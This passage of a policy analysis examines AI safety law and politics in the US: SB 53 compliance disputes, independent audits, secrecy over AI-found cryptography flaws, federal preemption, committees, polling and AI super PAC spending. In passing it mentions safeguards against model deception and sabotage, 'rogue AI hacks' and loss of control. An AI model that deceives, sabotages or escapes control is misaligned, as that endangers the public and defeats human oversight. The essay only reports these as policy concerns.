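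The percentages are approximate because AI models did much of the classification, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. But when other models repeated a sample of the work, the results also showed that companies failed to identify more than half of the changes and that most changes weakened commitments. Zhu proposes that companies list every changed commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker, which would take little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, though not of its largest one.

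### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

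If OpenAI's reading is right, the company kept its promise, but nobody outside it could have been sure what the promise was. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Legislatures could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

The state government has since sued OpenAI over other events. In late September, the attorney general subpoenaed the company while investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed in November, and the state still has to prove its claims. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public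 by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the first rogue AI hacks (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the outcome a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own security incidents (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

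### The case for independent verification

A company can comply with SB 53 and still be reckless. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a developer could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the developer then found that a model already on sale posed such a risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the danger. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law delivers "disclosure of intentions" and does not verify compliance.

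Defenders of SB 53 can answer that publishing a weak plan is embarrassing, and that a published promise gives the state something to enforce. Published promises are an improvement on private ones for these reasons. But the state first has to discover that a company has broken its promise, and ARI expects it to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Late amendments also narrowed which employees SB 53 protects as whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

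*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluations and legal protection for the researchers who carry them out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that California legislators added an outside evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its audits, and California may now reconsider. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers there want independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

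Government examiners already work on site at the largest American banks. An auditor who is on site every day can notice a skipped test that a yearly visitor would miss, but may also grow friendly with the people being inspected. Rotating auditors would reduce this risk.

A more basic problem is that the science of testing AI is immature, as the California report acknowledges. Nobody can yet certify with confidence that a highly capable model is safe, but an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results, and whether managers overruled the safety staff. Legislatures should therefore start by requiring audits of these facts, and treat an auditor's opinion on overall safety as one piece of evidence.

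### Reasons for secrecy

Companies most often withhold information to protect trade secrets. If a developer had to publish how it filters and combines its training data, rivals could copy the method, and companies would have less reason to invest in better ones. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose much more than most do and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model, so OpenAI or Anthropic might lose more from the same disclosures.

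Companies may also plead trade secrecy to avoid lawsuits. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contains copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues note that an honest summary can help copyright owners sue, while the civil penalty for breaking the rule is likely to be at most $2,500 per violation. By comparison, Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company may therefore find it cheaper to break the disclosure law than to supply evidence against itself.

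Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A detailed account of a company's defences helps people trying to steal its models, and some safety test results are themselves dangerous. The public needs to know that a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but doesn't need to see the conversation in which it did so. In most cases a company can publish what a test concluded while withholding any dangerous instructions the model produced.

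In a December 2026 case, the sensitive information was a discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure, and had told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

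The companies replied publicly on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival could find the same weakness next year, a pause would leave defenders a year behind without making anyone safer. A pause would make more sense if only two companies could make such discoveries, but other developers' models are improving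 quickly.

Goldwasser's argument about research is convincing, but it leaves open how long the results should stay secret. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Replacing an encryption method can take years because it is built into phones, bank cards and industrial equipment, so the deadline would have to be much longer. There should still be a deadline, because the public currently has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. The NSA would have a conflict of interest in deciding when to publish, since it protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, and might want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it.

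### Who should see what

Information that is too dangerous or valuable to publish can still go to a regulator or an auditor.

| Who sees it | What it suits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety commitments, summaries of test results, company profits | Voters, journalists and researchers can all check it | Rivals and attackers can read it too |
| A regulator | Unrepaired weaknesses, serious incidents, risks from unreleased models | Officials can order a company to act | Officials may lack expertise, or may protect the industry or themselves |
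| An auditor | Internal records, unredacted test results, staff interviews | The auditor can compare a company's claims with the evidence | The auditor may depend on the company for income |

Disclosure rules can combine confidential audits, reports to regulators and delayed publication. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. An auditor could examine the full results and confirm that the company restricted access to the model. The regulator would receive the list of flaws and make sure the software's makers knew about them. The public would learn immediately that the model had crossed a danger threshold and that an auditor had checked the response. It would learn the details after the hospitals had installed the repairs.

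An auditor who sees both the full report and the published version can also expose excessive secrecy by saying whether the company had a good reason for each deletion. Without such an auditor, readers can't tell whether a deletion protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

### The economic facts

Voters deciding how to share the gains from AI need figures on jobs, AI use and profits. Most of these figures could be published as national totals without endangering anyone. Yet Wan and colleagues found that the use of AI models and their effect on the economy were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

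Government surveys are the obvious source of data on jobs. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI in two of its surveys. In March 2026, a bipartisan group of senators asked the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to do much more. *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Demand Better Data on AI Workforce Impact* (2026), from Senator John Hickenlooper's office, reproduces their letter. The senators want questions about AI added to the monthly household survey that produces the unemployment rate. They also want a survey of employers to record the occupations and wages of people who are hired or leave, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. Finally, they want a new long-term study that would follow young Americans through their careers.

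A letter cannot compel the agencies to act. Hickenlooper has also introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act to improve information on how AI affects workers. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced another Senate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs and hiring due to AI.

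Employers may not be able to answer such questions accurately. Suppose a call centre buys an AI system, loses a large client and cuts 100 jobs in the same year. Its managers could blame either the AI or the lost client, and might choose whichever sounds better to investors. The senators' request for data on occupations and wages is therefore more valuable than their question about causes. Economists could compare hiring in occupations that use AI heavily with hiring in similar occupations that don't, without relying on employers' explanations.

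Deciding how to share the gains from AI would require knowing which occupations use it heavily, and developers hold the best data. OpenAI and others publish some figures on use, but they choose what to publish and when. A law could require large developers to report the total use of their AI to a statistical agency, broken down by industry and type of task. The agency could publish national totals without naming customers, as it does with other confidential business surveys. The figures alone would not show whether AI is replacing workers, because a law firm that doubles its use of AI might be replacing junior lawyers or taking on twice as many cases.

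Profits are easier to define but still hard to find out. Unlisted companies such as OpenAI don't have to publish accounts, and Alphabet's accounts don't show how much of its profit comes from AI. Some proposals for sharing the gains would force companies to produce these figures. Casar's tax would require them to calculate their AI revenue, and Sanders's bill would make them split off their AI operations into businesses with separate accounts. Tax returns are confidential, so Congress would also have to order the publication of totals.

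It would be better to collect employment data before passing the tax. A trigger rule that raises payments when AI displaces workers requires a record of earlier employment, and a survey that starts in 2028 cannot reliably reconstruct who did which job in 2026.

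## How have legislatures handled these questions?

In Congress, one group of members writes tax law and a mostly different group decides what companies must disclose, because each chamber normally sends a bill to the permanent committee that covers its subject. Most bills never get a markup, the meeting where committee members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The committee's chair decides whether to schedule one.

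| Subject | House committee | Senate committee | Senate votes usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI taxes, including a tax paid in shares | Ways and Means | Finance | 51, through a budget bill |
| Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Energy and Commerce | Commerce | 60 |
| Federal testing of AI models | Science, Space and Technology | Commerce | 60 |
| Layoff notices, help for displaced workers | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | 60 |
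| Yearly spending | Appropriations | Appropriations | 60 |

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Taxes and some spending can avoid this through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. Senators can object to any part of a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and that part then needs 60 votes to stay in. A tax on AI revenue should survive such an objection, but a duty to publish a safety framework almost certainly would not. Sanders's bill contains both kinds of provision. The transfer of shares would give the Treasury valuable assets, but opponents would probably challenge the board seats and the duty to split off AI businesses.

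The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. Sanders introduced his in the Senate, so the House could refuse to consider it even if the Senate passed it. The Senate usually avoids this problem by inserting its text into a tax bill that the House has already passed.

No committee considers both how to share the gains from AI and what developers must disclose. The commerce committees could require developers to report the profits and job losses that a tax would depend on, but they would not write the tax. This may be one reason none of the disclosure bills requires those figures.

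### Who writes the bill

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, rather than a committee, wrote the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but neither leads it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls them relatively junior and sees no sign that either party's leaders backed them. Much of the 269-page draft reused existing text. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen earlier bills that the draft incorporated, and Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's SB 53.

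Borrowing saved time but did not win over the people who control the agenda. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the chairman of Energy and Commerce for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the day it was released, and Representative Ted Lieu, one of its leaders, said the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year.

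At a markup in June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, but left questions about its funding and staffing unresolved. Congress had given CAISI up to $10 million for the year, about what Anthropic later took in every 80 minutes. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called that figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The Appropriations committees would still have to provide any money the bill authorised.

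At the same meeting, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about their effects on nearby communities. She did not offer it. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would automatically consider an amendment.

### Where the expertise comes from

Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Members now rely on their staff, the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and outside witnesses. In 2023 Representative Lieu and others proposed a commission on AI with 20 members from computing, industry, labour, government and civil society, ten chosen by each party. The commission would have written three reports over two years (Representative Lieu's office, 2023), but Congress never created it.

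Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, instead held private forums that year with technology executives, researchers and advocates. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. They had supported Schumer's aim of a bipartisan law but objected at the time to off-the-record meetings. Privacy may make witnesses more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking a company's advice against its interests. In the roadmap that followed, the Senate AI Working Group left the legislation to the existing committees and said it hoped they would keep consulting outside experts.

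AI companies have more staff for this work than congressional committees do, and they offer Congress complete plans. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out. The blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which states develop rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally, displacing the state versions. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway.

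In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her main objection is that Congress could cancel state laws in a day and leave companies for years under a federal system that did not yet work, because there are no accepted methods for measuring loss of control and no pool of qualified auditors. Khan notes that the danger is smaller for disclosure, because Congress could copy the existing duties from SB 53.

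Khan also points out that the deadline makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the audits themselves, which might be faster and more independent than licensing private firms. The blueprint also defines safety so narrowly that it leaves out job losses, fraud and discrimination. This is defensible in a law about catastrophes, but it also suits a company that sells AI to employers. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Legislators without their own experts would be choosing between two plans written by companies that the law would regulate.

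### What Congress leaves to an agency

Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave important details to the Commerce Department. Representative Trahan's office (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and another would govern the licensing of verifiers. The department would have to publish each proposal and invite comments before making it final.

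These rules could matter more than the bill's own wording. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal minimum could require more, but the 180-day deadline is optimistic. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan found still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would appoint the under secretary and, according to Bullock, has shown scepticism about AI safety.

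### The bargain over state laws

The hardest dispute in Congress has been over whether federal law should displace state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Republicans first tried this through a budget reconciliation bill, passed by the House in May 2025, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding so that it would count as a budget measure. The ban would have lifted state rules on developers and put almost no federal rules in their place. State attorneys general, child-safety groups and some Republicans objected, including Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

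President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked for a proposal for a national law. Governors and state lawmakers from both parties objected. The order gave developers the Justice Department's support in future lawsuits, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

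The June 2026 draft was a compromise with the states' defenders. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, accepted mandatory frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, while Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and California's law on training-data summaries would also be preempted. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

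The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn existing state protections from a floor into a ceiling. A federal ceiling, unlike a floor, overrides stricter state rules. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, liked the effort in general but objected to what it called aggressive audits.

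Nobody could say exactly which state laws the draft would cancel. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effects as well as its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law regulated. By the same reasoning, the draft could cancel a state rule on how companies may sell chatbots if they could obey it only by training the models differently. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly cancel Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He would accept a trade that replaced only the three frontier laws with stronger federal versions, but he considers the draft harmful as written, mainly because it would also block laws that states might pass from 2027 through 2029.

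Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption. Developers would still get a single national rulebook for catastrophic risk, but would lose the draft's protection from other state laws on AI development. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI audits, had criticised the draft, but in a statement published by Capitol Releases called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Some safety advocates and Democrats still objected to any preemption.

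The sponsors also dropped the draft's section on workers, which would have improved federal data on AI and jobs and put more information about AI in layoff notices. The FRONTIER Act kept only what *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's "frontier-oversight core". A narrower bill is easier to pass, but this one omits the provisions that would have supplied most of the evidence needed for a decision on sharing the gains.

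The bill did not pass before the election. One of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, but those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

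After Democrats won both chambers in November, two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act. It favoured the states more than the FRONTIER Act did, because states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. States and the groups that had defended them would get nearly everything they wanted, while developers would have to follow both national and state rules. Republicans who, like Scalise, see preemption as the main reason for a federal law have little cause to support it.

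### A committee for AI

Several senators want a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject, to look at AI as a whole. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create one. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for one to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Gallego's version would have members and leaders from both parties, the power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to recommend legislation. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, lists national security, workers, the economy and energy among the committee's subjects, so the committee could hear evidence on both safety and jobs.

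Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in a letter of 19 November to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wrote that the committee could complement the existing ones and help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI. That second goal might make Republicans less willing to join. Van Hollen has suggested a joint committee, with members from both the House and the Senate.

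The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to act fast in the new Congress. Cruz objects to a new committee, and so do members whose committees would lose work to it. Self-interest is an obvious motive, since jurisdiction over AI brings a committee attention and influence. But the existing committees already have staff who know the relevant law, and a new one would need months to hire its own.

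The new committee's usefulness would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor, as the Senate's select committee on intelligence can. A committee that could only make recommendations would study AI taxes and disclosure together, then give its findings to the Finance and Commerce committees, which could ignore them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, had full control of nuclear legislation in both chambers. It built up expertise, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A safer design might let an AI committee write disclosure rules and gather economic evidence but leave tax rates to the tax committees. It could also require those committees to respond publicly to the AI committee's findings.

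### What a Democratic Congress can do

From January 2027 Democrats will choose every committee chair and decide which bills reach a vote. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to Hickenlooper's letter. With 56, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes on a disclosure bill, but they could pass a tax through reconciliation without Republican votes.

Either bill would then go to Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He softened his tone in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds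 of the votes in each chamber, or 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans.

Public ownership stakes in AI companies might be easier to negotiate than a tax. In June Trump spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, though he was describing stakes the companies would discuss with him, not the compulsory transfer of half their stock. Democrats could also attach AI rules to the annual defence or spending bills, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

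Congressional committee chairs can hold public hearings and subpoena developers for data on profits, layoffs and safety incidents without the president's signature. Unlike the FTC, a committee can usually publish what it collects. A subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, and deciding how to tax AI companies clearly qualifies. Subpoenas would produce information more slowly and less completely than a disclosure law, because companies can contest them in court, but they could give the tax committees some evidence in 2027.

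If Congress and the president cannot agree, state laws stay in force. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave those laws in place, though it may add a federal standard. Keeping state laws strengthens Democrats' position, because developers want a national law partly to escape the patchwork of state rules. Bullock warns that delay also has a drawback. In June the administration used export controls to keep foreigners from using an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Without a law, he expects more such decisions, made case by case and without clear legal authority.

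### States as places to experiment

A state can try a law without committing the whole country to it, and other states can copy it if it works. New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53 without waiting to see whether it worked. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 six months after it did. The two states could judge whether SB 53 was politically possible and whether companies would tolerate it, but they had almost no evidence that it made AI safer.

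Copying still had advantages, because a developer can prepare one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. This weakens the complaint that state frontier laws create a costly patchwork. The complaint is stronger for AI laws in general, since Colorado and Texas regulate different things in different ways. The shared text also gave Congress a starting point that both parties could accept.

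Comparing the states will reveal little about which version works best, because they regulate the same few companies. If Illinois's audits make OpenAI more careful, people in California will benefit just as much, and the two states' results will look the same. Researchers could instead compare how companies behave before and after the audits begin in 2028, though other changes in those years would make the audits' effect hard to isolate.

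States may also lack the staff to run a good experiment. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits, and Bullock fears that without such rules auditors will compete to be the least demanding. If the audits achieve little, it will be hard to tell whether auditing itself failed or whether Illinois lacked the means to supervise it. Virginia chose to study the idea first, with a law that imposes no audits but tells state officials to assess whether a system of independent verifiers would be feasible and what effects it would have.

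## What do voters want, and what can elections and ballot measures settle?

In polls, most Americans say they want both a share of AI companies and more information about them. The best single survey on the two decisions is Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The polling company surveyed 1,690 US adults on its own behalf from 18 to 29 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

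| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies must transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the public | 69% | 82% | 59% |
| The same proposal, with Senator Sanders named as its author | 64% | Not published | 48% |
| AI companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Independent outsiders must review the most powerful models | 89% | 91% | 87% |
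| The government may block the release of a system that poses a risk | 81% | 83% | 80% |

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on disclosure. But Verasight did not ask people whether publishing a test result is worth the risk that hackers could use it, who should choose the reviewer, or whether a federal rule should override a stricter state one. The bills in Congress differ on these points, so the 89% figure is a reason for legislators to act but little guide to what a bill should say. The figures may also be somewhat high, because people tend to agree with pollsters' statements.

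Respondents preferred the government to the companies as a judge of safety, but trusted neither very much. In a dispute over safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 15% the companies. When the question named Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the government over a new model, 30% trusted the government more, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and more than half chose neither. Only 9% thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were a genuine attempt to protect the public.

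The largest survey on taxes and payments comes from CSAIP, a group that develops policies for spreading the gains from AI. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports support for 79 economic policies, measured by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no "don't know" option. A net score of +40 therefore means 70% in favour and 30% against. Twelve policies reached that score, and 61 of the 79 had more supporters than opponents.

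Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. Of the 48 policies that mention AI directly, 31 had majority support, which implies that 30 of the 31 policies that don't mention it directly did too. Voters therefore seem more comfortable with familiar programmes than with mechanisms designed for AI, such as a token tax or a public wealth fund. CSAIP warns that the most popular policies may not be the best ones, and retraining would help little if AI left too few jobs to retrain for.

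### How firm are these opinions?

Verasight randomly assigned respondents to see a version of the question that named Sanders or one that didn't. Support was five points lower overall, and 11 points lower among Republicans, when the question named him. The overall drop could be chance, because each version went to only about half the sample and the margin of error on the difference is a little over five points. The Republican drop is less likely to be chance, because the margin for Republicans would be roughly ten points if they made up about a third of the sample.

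Republicans may be more open to public ownership when a Republican proposes it. In August 2025, after the Trump administration took its stake in Intel, PUP Research surveyed 600 people online about government stakes in companies. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the firm's conclusion that support was "clear and bipartisan".

According to Verasight's description, neither version of its question mentioned any drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists property rights and lost investment among the objections. Someone whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares might also answer differently after learning that the transfer would halve the fund's percentage stake. CSAIP did give respondents opposing arguments, and ownership policies then did worse than job programmes. But the two surveys tested different proposals, so comparing their results can't show how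 much opposing arguments reduce support.

Most voters also care more about other issues, so even a very common opinion about AI can still decide few votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues that people said they cared about. The sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had reason to want a higher ranking. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast, as did 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll three weeks later, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

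### What a general election can tell a legislator

Voters in a general election choose among candidates who each hold positions on dozens of issues. The winner can even hold the less popular position on every issue. For example, an election might have five equal groups of voters, two parties and three issues that matter equally to everyone. Party A supports a tax on AI and Party B opposes it.

| Voters | Prefer on prices | Prefer on immigration | Prefer on the AI tax | Vote for |
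|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | A | B | A |
| Group 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Group 3 | B | A | A | A |
| Group 4 | B | B | B | B |
| Group 5 | B | B | B | B |

A party can win 60% of the vote even though 60% of voters prefer its opponent on each issue, including tax policy. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real voters give some issues much more weight than others, which makes an election result an even poorer guide to their opinion on the issue they rank last.

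Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue, while *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Both accounts can be true. A voter may resent a data centre for raising electricity bills without having any view on who should own OpenAI or what a safety framework must contain.

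Some winners did campaign on a specific question of who gets the money. In Texas, James Talarico won a US Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection that the exemption costs about $3.3 billion. Talarico can reasonably claim support for ending it, though a US senator cannot repeal a state tax exemption. A Democrat who never mentioned public ownership has a much weaker claim to a mandate for the Sanders bill.

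### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related election spending. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs heavily, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

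Anthropic's money reached Public First indirectly. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Donations that pay for a group's other work can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

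By late June, groups that favour regulation, which Fortune (2026) calls "pro-safety", had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups. Much of this money went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in which Bores ran. The table shows that race and several competitive November races. The New York figures are from Stan, and most of the others are from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

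| Race | Group | Spending | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Leading the Future | $8.1 million | Against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, primary | Public First | About $15 million | For Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count | For Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
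| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 | For Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

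Two Democratic operatives formed the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose Leading the Future, and its backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The conservative Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and $810,000 on the one in Maine, both of whom lost.

Party explains most of these results better than AI does. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either side lost, but Republicans lost many close races that year. The New York primary is also weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, campaigned on AI safety too. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than over the RAISE Act. A voter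 could have rejected Bores for that reason and still supported everything in the Act.

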